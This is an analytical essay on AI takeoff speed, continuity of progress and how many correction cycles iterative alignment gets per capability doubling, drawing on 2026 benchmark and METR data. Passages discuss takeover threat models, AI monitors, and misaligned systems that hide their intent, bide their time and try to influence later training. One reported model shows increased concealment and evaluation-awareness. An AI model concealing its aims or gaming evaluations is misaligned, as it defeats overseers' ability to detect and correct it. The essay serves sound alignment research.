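# Calendar time and continuity of progress: what iterative AI alignment needs

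## Iterative alignment and the two meanings of "slow takeoff"

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as the people who build and use them intend. Iterative alignment means doing that work in repeated rounds as the systems grow more capable. In each round, researchers observe a failure, fix it, test the fix and apply what they learned to the next system. The approach is attractive because nobody has to foresee every fault.

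Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to break into a car, but a tester finds that it will explain if the request is framed as a scene from a novel, a kind of trick called a jailbreak. Researchers find that nearly all the refusals in the training data were responses to blunt requests, so the model learned to react to a request's wording and hardly at all to its purpose. They add disguised requests to the data and retrain the model. Then they test it on the original trick, on new variations, and on harmless crime fiction, which it should still write. When they train the next model, they include the disguised requests from the start and reuse the tests.

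*Takeoff*, part of a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, also uses the patching of jailbreaks as its example. In its account, developers can fix each weakness in the next version as long as progress is slow. If progress is fast enough, they may have to fix every weakness before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix is ready. But a round of correction can fail even when there is plenty of time. If the next model differs greatly from the last one, the old tests may target the wrong faults and the old fix may not work.

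Most of the argument about pace concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Describing its pace requires a capability measure, such as a test score, the length of the tasks that a system can finish, or the output of an economy that uses it. The doubling time is the calendar time in which the chosen measure doubles, and it means little unless the measure is named. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). AI systems could improve a great deal without changing that figure.

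### How "slow" came to mean "smooth"

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" in its everyday sense and classified takeoffs by how long they last. Barnett (2020) summarizes his categories in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. (Barnett adds that some critics would rather measure the work that alignment requires than the duration.) Bostrom thought that a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and let people test increasingly powerful technology without each test posing an existential risk. These benefits are very close to those that iterative alignment is meant to provide, and Bostrom associated them with a takeoff lasting decades or more.

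An older dispute used similar words for a different question. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system would suddenly outstrip the world's ability to control it, or whether many projects would advance more or less together. Hanson's side came to be called "slow". Yet Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, and Barnett points out that describing him as expecting slow growth is inaccurate.

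The most quoted definition now comes from *Takeoff speeds*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Christiano similarly expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.) Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without the four-year doubling before it. In a third case, which Barnett calls "no takeoff", world output never doubles within a single year.

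Output that doubles in 25 years grows by just under 3 percent a year. A four-year doubling requires about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling 100 percent. Christiano's criterion describes the order in which the world passes through these stages. Growth must reach 19 percent and stay there long enough before it reaches 100 percent, so a jump straight from 3 percent to 100 percent fails the criterion. This requires some calendar time, since the four-year doubling takes four years, but the criterion doesn't limit how fast change can be afterwards.

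Christiano expects the intermediate stage because he thinks a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) would have almost as large an impact as the real thing. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this pattern. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third. Yudkowsky rejects the inference from similar technology to similar impact. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain machinery of humans but far less than 10 percent of the effect on the world.

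Whoever is right about that, the process that Christiano calls slow would not feel slow to anyone living through it. CeSIA's textbook passes on his comparison with the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, which would squeeze a century of change into somewhere between one and ten years. Christiano gave a still more striking illustration when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in an online chat. At some point, he said, AI makes the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. Six months later it may do so again, and three months after that again. If every interval is half as long as the one before, the series adds up to

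6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months,

however many doublings it contains. No real process would follow the series to its end, since something would run short first. Still, the example has no jump in it anywhere, and almost everything happens within a year.

People nevertheless continued to associate "slow takeoff" with the benefit that Bostrom had associated with a takeoff lasting decades. In Alexander's summary of the debate, a slow takeoff leaves time to test AIs slightly below human level, so people do not have to get everything right in advance, whereas in a fast takeoff they would have to prepare their alignment theory without trial and error. This contrast is reasonable if "slow" refers to calendar time, but it needs further argument if "slow" means only that the stages come in order.

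### Which takeoff finishes first?

In 2021, Yudkowsky objected more to how Christiano presented the label than to the word "slow" itself. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff seems to mean that AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. He replied that on most slow-takeoff views, the large impact comes later if one counts forward from the present. It comes earlier only if one counts back from when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes reachable, and where one places that date depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales. In the graph he considered correct, the slow curve begins to rise a little before the fast curve peaks, and peaks later.

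He also objected to using world output as the measure. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI abruptly ended the world. If the AI's subsequent consumption of the solar system counts as the first one-year doubling, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. So the two men could agree on what the criterion meant and still disagree completely about what people would see beforehand.

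Raemon (2024), a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects to the term itself in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. He used to think that "slow takeoff" meant one that needs more calendar time. He now weakly expects it to need less on average, because when progress is smooth, AI at each stage helps to build its successors, whereas when progress is sharp, AI contributes little to AI development until near the end. He would prefer "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard", and fears that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have more time than they do. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson also thinks the label is a misnomer.

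A simple example illustrates Raemon's argument. Suppose superintelligence is ten years of research away at the speed of unaided humans. If AI doesn't help until the last step, superintelligence arrives after ten years. Now suppose progress is smoother, and AI doubles the speed of research after four years and doubles it again two years later. The first four years yield four years' worth of research, and the next two yield another four. The remaining two years' worth take only six months, so superintelligence arrives after six and a half years.

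The calculation depends on holding the ten years fixed, which Yudkowsky would dispute. If one missing insight is enough and it is five years of research away, the jumpy world arrives first. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, also thinks that slower takeoffs probably go with a longer wait for the first milestone, which in her discussion is the full automation of scientific work. Raemon's argument shows that smoothness doesn't guarantee extra time, but whether smooth takeoffs are generally quicker depends on how far away the jump would be, which nobody has measured.

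### Start, duration and smoothness

There is another complication in the example. The smooth world reaches superintelligence sooner, but for two and a half years before that date people have AI that speeds up research, which they can study and correct. In the jumpy world they have nothing of the kind until the last step. "Faster" is therefore true of the date of arrival and false of the period in which people can watch increasingly capable systems at work. Three quantities are involved, and the argument goes more easily when they have separate names:

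- the time until takeoff starts, which the literature calls "timelines";
- the time that takeoff lasts, from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it; and
- the smoothness of takeoff, meaning how far it is free of jumps, where a jump is a gain between consecutive systems much larger than the earlier trend would predict.

The timeline, speed and continuity of takeoff do not determine one another. Takeoff might be forty years away, last six months and still pass through every intermediate level. It might also start next year and last for decades, with long flat stretches between a few large jumps. CeSIA's textbook likewise separates these three properties, and suggests thinking of continuity as a measure of surprise.

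Some people who make decisions about AI confuse the three. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described a two-by-two grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. He wrote that many at the company consider short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest quadrant, partly because a slower takeoff gives more time to work out by experiment how to solve the safety problem. The grid does not cover whether progress is smooth. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), an attempt by outsiders to reconstruct the strongest case for this view, adds the word "continuous" on the guess that Altman probably meant it. The difference matters because a safety plan that relies on having years to experiment can fail for different reasons than one that relies on each model resembling the last.

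If "slow" and "fast" refer only to how long takeoff lasts, and "smooth" and "jumpy" only to its shape, there are four combinations:

| | Smooth | Jumpy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (years or decades) | For thirty years, each new model is a little better than the last, much as the trend predicted. | Over thirty years, capability barely moves for long stretches, and then a new training method achieves more in one step than the previous decade did. |
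| Fast (months or less) | Within a single year, AI passes through every level between human ability and far beyond it, with a slightly better model every few days. | A laboratory trains a system far ahead of anything before it, and within a week that system has produced a successor further ahead still. |

Two of these cases are easy to judge for iterative alignment. In a slow and smooth takeoff, developers have time to finish each repair, and the next model is similar enough for the repair to be useful. In a fast and jumpy takeoff, neither is true, so any safeguards would have to work on the first attempt.

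The mixed cases are harder to judge. In the chatbot example, a fast and smooth takeoff makes the next model so similar that the new training data on disguised requests would probably work on it, but a hundred models may have come and gone before anyone finishes testing. In a slow and jumpy takeoff, the researchers finish their tests and have years left to work on theory, build better tools and check one another's work. Then a model arrives with abilities that none of its predecessors had, and nobody knows how much of the repair still applies. CeSIA's textbook says that continuity lets researchers test safety measures on weaker systems and be more confident that they will work on stronger ones, and that a slow takeoff gives them time to adjust those measures. It is less clear which property would leave more chances to correct mistakes if researchers could have only one.

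## Continuity: smooth with respect to what?

People who describe AI progress as "continuous" may mean that capability has no breaks, that it rises no faster than some limit, or that each system is only a little better than the last. A limit on speed or step size helps someone who has to correct mistakes, but the absence of breaks alone does not.

### Unbroken curves, speed limits and small steps

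In mathematics, a curve is continuous at a point if, for any margin one chooses, however narrow, the curve stays within it for some distance on either side. That distance has no minimum, so a curve that climbs almost vertically is as continuous as a gentle slope. Suppose capability C, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows the S-shaped curve

C(t) = 100 / (1 + e^(−kt)),

where t is time and k sets the steepness. Capability then goes from 1 to 99 in a time of about 9.2/k. With k at 0.92 per year the climb takes ten years, and with k at 9.2 per hour it takes one hour. Both curves are perfectly continuous.

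Developers build one model and then another, so AI progress is a series of points rather than a curve. Anyone can draw a continuous line through a finite set of points, so strict continuity is consistent with any list of past models.

A bounded rate of change is a stronger condition. It holds if capability never rises by more than a fixed amount per unit of time. Suppose the limit is 2 points a month, and researchers need three months to get from a mistake to a tested fix. When the fix is ready, the best systems are at most 6 points more capable than they were when the mistake occurred. That may still be too much for the fix to work, but the researchers know in advance the largest increase in capability they have to plan for.

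If the gap between consecutive systems is bounded, each system exceeds its predecessor by no more than a fixed amount, whether it arrives a year or an hour later. Suppose tests and fixes stay valid for systems up to 5 points stronger, and the largest gap is 3 points. Tests and fixes developed on one system will then work on the next, but perhaps not on the one after that, which could be 6 points stronger. Researchers can keep up by updating their tests for each new system, if they have time to do so.

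Meeting one limit does not guarantee meeting the other. A laboratory that improves its methods by 2 points a month still takes steps of 72 points if it trains only one system every three years. If a laboratory trains a system every hour, each half a point better than the last, its steps are tiny but it gains 12 points a day.

What we plot capability against also matters. Suppose every tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points to a model's capability score. Plotted against computation, progress looks the same whether computation grows tenfold in a year or in a week. A developer who trains a new model at each tenfold increase takes 10-point steps either way, but people have a year to study each model in the first case and a week in the second. Smoothness with respect to inputs can therefore keep the steps small, but it doesn't determine how quickly they come.

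### Google DeepMind's "approximate continuity"

Google DeepMind's approach to safety relies on the assumption that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). The approach does not assume that progress will be smooth over calendar time, because Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will automate research and set off a loop of accelerating progress.

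The assumption lets Shah and colleagues test their methods on each generation of models and look for flaws that appear only as capability rises. It also lets them plan for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leave preparing for arbitrarily powerful systems until later. For instance, if the trend suggests that models will soon be useful for cyberattacks, developers can improve their detection of misuse beforehand. Shah and colleagues concede that this approach would fail if a single step led from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, because they would very likely fail to foresee some major problem.

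In a footnote, they write that a sufficiently drastic acceleration, where the curve is nearly vertical, would have much the same implications as a jump, so they count it as one. This applies only to acceleration in capability relative to computation, research effort and data, not relative to time. Their assumption is therefore a loose limit on slope, which is a stronger condition than mathematical continuity.

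Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that AI with expert skill in machine-learning research would cause a large jump in calendar time. They hold that their continuity assumption would survive, since automated research is itself an input. They also expect AI to speed up safety work. Their position is consistent, but it makes the assumption hard to check just when the stakes are highest. We can count a computer's operations, but it is much less clear how to count research effort when it comes from thousands of copies of a model that improves every month. Almost any gain would look on trend if we credited the copies with enough effort.

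The continuity is "approximate" because Shah and colleagues tolerate some surprises, as long as these are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump is too large if a model goes in one step from being unable to do a task at all to doing it reliably. They worry less about moderately large jumps, because the harms they have in mind depend on complex plans, which require reliable performance. An agent that fails at one step in ten will complete a twenty-step plan only about 12 percent of the time.

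Shah and colleagues accept occasional surprises that developers can handle with reasonable effort. An emergency effort after each surprise may work now and then, but they consider it unsustainable as a general strategy. A jump is too general if it improves performance on all kinds of tasks. When only one ability suddenly improves, the model's other abilities will probably limit its performance on real tasks. Shah and colleagues attach no numbers to frequency or breadth, so two people could disagree about whether the same surprise was tolerable.

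### How good is the evidence?

Part of their case concerns technology in general. When thousands of researchers try to improve one quantity, they divide the work into many smaller problems. If progress depends on solving all of them, the unsolved problems soon limit the gains from a breakthrough on one. If each can contribute separately, total progress is the sum of many partly independent gains, which is steadier than the individual gains. Shah and colleagues cite a historical search by Grace and others, who found several cases in which a metric advanced by more than a century's worth of earlier progress at once, but they still put the base rate for such a jump in AI relatively low. Their reasoning depends on the division into problems staying roughly the same. Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach if a new paradigm replaced current methods.

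The evidence from AI itself is mixed. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation the model required. Owen extrapolated performance on broad benchmarks through a tenfold increase in computation and was off by up to 20 percentage points. With an error that large, a forecast of 60 percent could mean an actual score anywhere from 40 to 80 percent.

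How many months of warning such a forecast gives also depends on how fast computation grows. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so a forecaster who can predict the effects of a tenfold increase can give developers about 20 months' notice. If computation grew tenfold in two months, an equally accurate forecast would give them two months' notice.

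Performance on a single task is harder to predict than an average over many tasks. Researchers call an ability "emergent" if it is absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found that most reported jumps stay within 50 percentage points. They found only a few in which a model went from chance to above 90 percent, including GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task chosen to trip up language models. In both cases computation had grown roughly tenfold or more, so models of intermediate size might have shown gradual improvement.

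Some of these jumps may come from how researchers score models. Suppose a model has to produce a twenty-word answer and gets credit only if every word is right. If it gets each word right 90 percent of the time, it earns credit for about 12 percent of its answers. At 95 percent per word it earns credit for 36 percent, and at 99 percent for 82 percent. A nine-point gain in accuracy per word therefore raises the score by seventy points. Schaeffer and colleagues, whom Shah and colleagues cite, found that most apparent cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, involved multiple-choice questions or answers that had to match exactly. When they switched to metrics that give partial credit, the trends became smoother and more predictable.

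Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a smoother metric may help little. People often care about the all-or-nothing result, because a program with one wrong line may not run. If researchers discover the smoother metric only after seeing the jump, they could not have used it as a warning.

The paper also contains a caveat about elicitation, which covers techniques for getting more out of a model after its main training, such as better prompts or surrounding software. If outsiders discover a technique that works through ordinary access, users of a released model suddenly gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety. A limit on the gap between consecutive systems does not prevent this, because no new system has appeared.

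Shah and colleagues take threshold effects most seriously among the arguments for future jumps. Some level of coherence in reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. They doubt this because large jumps are rare in other fields, even though thresholds are common there. Overall, they judge the evidence for their assumption relatively robust. That seems fair for broad averages over moderate increases in scale, but the evidence is much weaker support for predicting when a particular dangerous ability will arrive.

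### Does continuity matter more than clock time?

Matthew Barnett thinks the clock time between AGI and superintelligence matters less than whether a single project breaks the trend and gains abilities far beyond everything before it. His example is software that generates pictures of faces, which went from crude black-and-white images in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018, although each paper made only a small improvement on the last.

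Barnett argues that if AI in general develops this way, each new system will be only slightly more capable than earlier ones, including the AIs that monitor it. Before any system succeeds in turning against its developers, others will have tried and failed, and developers can learn from those failures and correct later systems. When something does go wrong, it will look more like a bad product launch than a takeover.

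The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit emphasizes that without an abrupt jump from harmless systems to dangerous ones, there will be intermediate systems, such as ones that are fairly general but limited, or inclined to deceive people but bad at it. Developers could track a model's performance on a set of deception tasks and slow down or stop when it starts to rise. They would probably have more than one try at alignment. They might also align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to keep its successors aligned.

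Both arguments need small gaps between actual systems. A continuous curve passes through every intermediate level, but a half-dangerous system exists only if somebody trains it, and people learn from it only if they study it before moving on. Small steps also compound, so a hundred improvements of 5 percent make the last system about 130 times as capable as the first. People then depend on AI monitors only slightly weaker than the systems they watch, which works as long as the monitors are trustworthy.

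We also don't know whether weak systems will fail where people can see them. A misaligned system that cannot win has no reason to reveal itself. It might behave well, try to influence the training of later systems, and wait. Barnett replies that a system able to hide its intentions indefinitely would already have succeeded in defecting, and he expects failed attempts before that. But this only restates the question of whether systems acquire the motive to deceive before the skill, since nobody will see a clumsy attempt if the skill comes first.

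According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report of November 2026, Anthropic says its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 is better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several evaluations, especially when overseers cannot see its reasoning, although its absolute performance on new tests of covert action remains low. This resembles the intermediate stage Kulveit expects. Anthropic also says the model voices suspicion of being evaluated more often than its other recent models do, which makes it harder to judge how the model would behave in real use. A developer might therefore have an intermediate system to study and still learn less from it than Kulveit hopes.

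Even if each system is only slightly stronger than the last, their combined effect may not grow as gradually. Misaligned systems that are too weak to take over may still follow most instructions and make money, so each company has a reason to deploy more of them, and each deployment adds only a little risk. Together, the systems might eventually become strong enough to get out of control, even though no single model made a leap. Kulveit himself warns that humanity could end up powerless even if individual systems were almost perfectly aligned.

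The claim that developers will learn from failures depends on their having enough calendar time. A failed deception shows them that something is wrong but not what caused it, and they may keep patching the visible symptom until a system passes the tests with its underlying fault intact. Finding the cause takes time, and so does Kulveit's plan to slow down when a curve steepens, since somebody has to notice the change, believe it and act on it.

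Finally, people may recognize the smooth variable only in retrospect. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted a date for superhuman play that was off by only a year. Many observers still saw a sudden leap when DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated a professional Go player in 2015. Progress had slowed for a while after Yamashita's forecast, so anyone who repeated his calculation about a year before AlphaGo's victory would probably have predicted a later date. Another burst of progress came in the weeks just before the victory. The jump also looks smaller if one plots playing strength against the effort spent on learning, but few people had reason to prefer that axis before the match.

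### ARC-AGI-3 and the Epoch index in 2026

In 2026, two widely used measures gave very different impressions of the same models. One was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve every environment and the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to R&D World. On September 3, less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 percent for OpenAI's new model.

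The other was a broad average, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI, the research organization that publishes the index and tracks AI progress, reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.4 Pro, the leading model in early March 2026, scored 158.6. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166. That is a gain of a little over 7 points in six months, compared with the 7 points predicted from the trend.

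Two models released in between help show how scores rose. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 around the start of June, then a record, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in late July.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5 | 0.5% | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 1.5% | 157.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.2% | 161.6 |
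| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 62.7% | 166 |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose twentyfold while the index rose by about 4 points. The comparison is not perfect. Astra's 62.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that every developer's models use to play the games on equal terms. But the code update linked from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* had reworded the default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. Better prompting may explain some of the gain since March, but hardly most of it.

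An average hides movement in its parts. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The index is also too imprecise to reveal a moderate jump. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for Opus 5 runs from 158.9 to 164.7, a width equal to about five months of progress at the current trend. A second broad average gives a similar picture. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, found that Astra scored 53, which was 6 points above its predecessor and tied for first place.

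The index itself also hasn't always followed one line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024. The slope changed then, without a jump in the index. Still, extending the earlier slope for two years from that point would have predicted only a little more than half of the actual rise.

The choice of harness made almost as much difference on ARC-AGI-3 as several months of new models. ARC Prize also tested Astra with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations. The best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, it rose from 17.5 to 98.0 percent. These are the sudden gains from elicitation that Shah and colleagues worry about, with the same model underneath. (Critics cited in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered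 the AGI era* object that rival developers cannot use the adapter, which makes the higher figure a poor basis for comparing companies.)

By November, scores at the top of the scale had little room left to rise. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's next model. That is a tenth of a point above Astra's result with the adapter and 37 points above its result on the Standard harness. Broader tests leave more room for improvement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

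It is debatable whether Google DeepMind should count the rise on ARC-AGI-3 as a tolerable surprise. On the Standard harness, the record reached 30 percent before it reached 63, so no single model took it from failure to reliable success. The steady index suggests that the gain was narrow. But learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment is a fairly general skill, and ARC Prize considers Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do. Neither measure is plotted against computation or research effort, so the figures cannot show whether capability jumped relative to those inputs.

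The low spring scores also hid some ability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how models noticed the effect of a single action but could not use it to understand the game. In one environment, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned how to rotate a container by its fourth step and had seen how to dip it in paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture and scored zero. In September, ARC Prize observed a nearly binary pattern in frontier models, where a model that grasps the mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A model can therefore come close to understanding a game while its score stays near zero.

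In the spring of 2026, neither the index nor the ARC-AGI-3 scores would have given reason for alarm to a developer who relied on a test environment being too unfamiliar for a model to figure out. The best warning was in the records of individual games, which showed that models already understood single moves, but only the later results made clear how little else they needed.

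## Research cycles per capability doubling

If everything on Earth ran ten times faster, including computers, training runs, experiments, meetings and human thought, only someone with a clock that had not sped up could tell. A developer that used to train a new model every four months would train one every twelve days, and researchers who used to need six weeks to get from a failure to a tested fix would need about four days. They would complete as many fixes between models as before, so nobody would lose a chance to correct a mistake.

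If AI progress speeds up tenfold and nothing else does, a new model arrives every twelve days but a fix still takes six weeks, so three newer models are out before researchers finish repairing the first. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, considers such a speed-up in a 2026 paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI. If AI research ran ten times as fast as people alone could manage, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Ord thinks this would bring many of the dangers of explosive growth, even though the curve of progress would keep its basic shape.

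A stretch of calendar time is therefore long or short only relative to the speed of correction. One way to express this is the number of research cycles per doubling of capability,

N = doubling time / cycle time.

The cycle time runs from noticing a failure to having a tested fix. During one cycle, capability grows by a factor of

2^(cycle time / doubling time) = 2^(1/N).

If N is 4, the best systems become 19 percent more capable between the time somebody notices a failure and the time the fix is ready. If N is 1, they become twice as capable, and if N is one half, they become four times as capable.

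The growth factor relates the pace of progress to the size of capability steps. Suppose a fix developed on one system still works on systems up to 25 percent more capable. N must then be at least 3.1, because otherwise the best systems will be too capable for each fix by the time it is ready.

N is the number of rounds that follow one another. If ten teams each repair a different fault in the same six weeks, they complete ten repairs but only one round, since no team could use what the others learned.

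### METR's time horizons

To put numbers into the formula, we need a capability measure that people have tracked for years and that has a meaningful doubling time. The usual choice is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

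A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can do half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR first put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

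By METR's later estimate, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has one of 320 minutes. That is about 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. METR fits a line through many models instead of comparing two, and the result depends on the period covered. Its first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, since 2019. Its January 2026 estimates, from a larger set of tasks, were a doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for models released since 2024 (METR, 2026).

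Other estimates from 2026 fall in between. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. The post also predicts that progress will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) makes up a sizable share of spending on computation.

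The table below combines three of these doubling times with three assumed cycle times. Each cell gives N, followed in brackets by the factor by which the time horizon grows during one cycle.

| Doubling time of the time horizon | One-week cycle | Six-week cycle | Six-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days (METR's first estimate, March 2025) | 29.6 (×1.02) | 4.9 (×1.15) | 1.1 (×1.84) |
| About four months (several readings from 2026) | 17.4 (×1.04) | 2.9 (×1.27) | 0.7 (×2.83) |
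| 89 days (METR, January 2026, models since 2024) | 12.7 (×1.06) | 2.1 (×1.39) | 0.5 (×4.14) |

A week might be enough to add training examples against a known jailbreak and rerun the old tests. It would leave little time for thorough evaluation, since METR needs at least one to two weeks just to measure a single model's time horizon. A fix that requires a new training method would more plausibly take six months.

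When the doubling time falls from 207 to 89 days, a team with a six-week cycle completes less than half as many rounds per doubling. To get back to 4.9 rounds, it would have to cut its cycle to 18 days. The team with the six-month cycle finishes slightly more than one round per doubling at the older pace. At the newer pace, if it notices a fault in a model with a one-hour horizon, the best models have a horizon of about four hours by the time it has a fix.

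### How far to trust the doubling times

The table is more precise than the data behind it. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only 5 of those and relies on estimates for the rest. If a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks, the tests can't show whether its horizon is just beyond them or far beyond them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

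Estimates were already imprecise below that level. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The bounds are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be real or a statistical artifact.

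N depends on the slope of the trend, which is steadier than the individual points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Some tasks had few human attempts, and METR had left failed attempts out of its averages. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons move together and the slope stays the same. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

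The choice of tasks matters more. Models released since 2024 had a doubling time of 109 days on METR's old set of tasks and 89 days on the new one. For a team with a six-week cycle, switching to the new set lowers N from 2.6 to 2.1, although the team and the pace of AI development are the same.

METR changed its tests again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, judge that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations is part of a correction cycle, so a model's time horizon on programming tasks may grow much faster than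 its usefulness for shortening that cycle.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

So far the doubling time has been constant. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on, while a research cycle always takes 1.5 months. The doublings form the same kind of series as Christiano's example of AI research that keeps speeding up, and they all fit into

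12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

Sixteen cycles of 1.5 months fit in 24 months. The first four doublings last 22.5 months, so 15 of the 16 cycles fall within them.

| Doubling | Length | Cycles at 1.5 months each | Cycle time that would keep N at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 8 | 1.5 months |
| Second | 6 months | 4 | 23 days |
| Third | 3 months | 2 | 11 days |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 1 | 6 days |
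| Fifth | 23 days | 0.5 | 3 days |
| All later ones together | 23 days | 0.5 | ever shorter |

Researchers complete eight rounds of fixes during the first year and may feel that they have the problem under control. After the fourth doubling, systems are 16 times as capable as at the start. Researchers then have time for only one more round, and every later doubling happens while they are working on it.

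In the last column, cycle time shrinks in proportion, so N stays at 8 at every doubling, as in the world where everything speeds up together. But by the tenth doubling, researchers would have to notice a failure, find its cause, fix it and test the fix in about two hours.

If research cycles get shorter, but more slowly than the doublings do, N still falls. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the last, while cycles become 30 percent shorter with each doubling. N then goes 8, 5.7, 4.1, 2.9 and so on. Compared with cycles of constant length, the total rises from 16 cycles to 28, and researchers can complete at least one full cycle in each of the first seven doublings instead of the first four.

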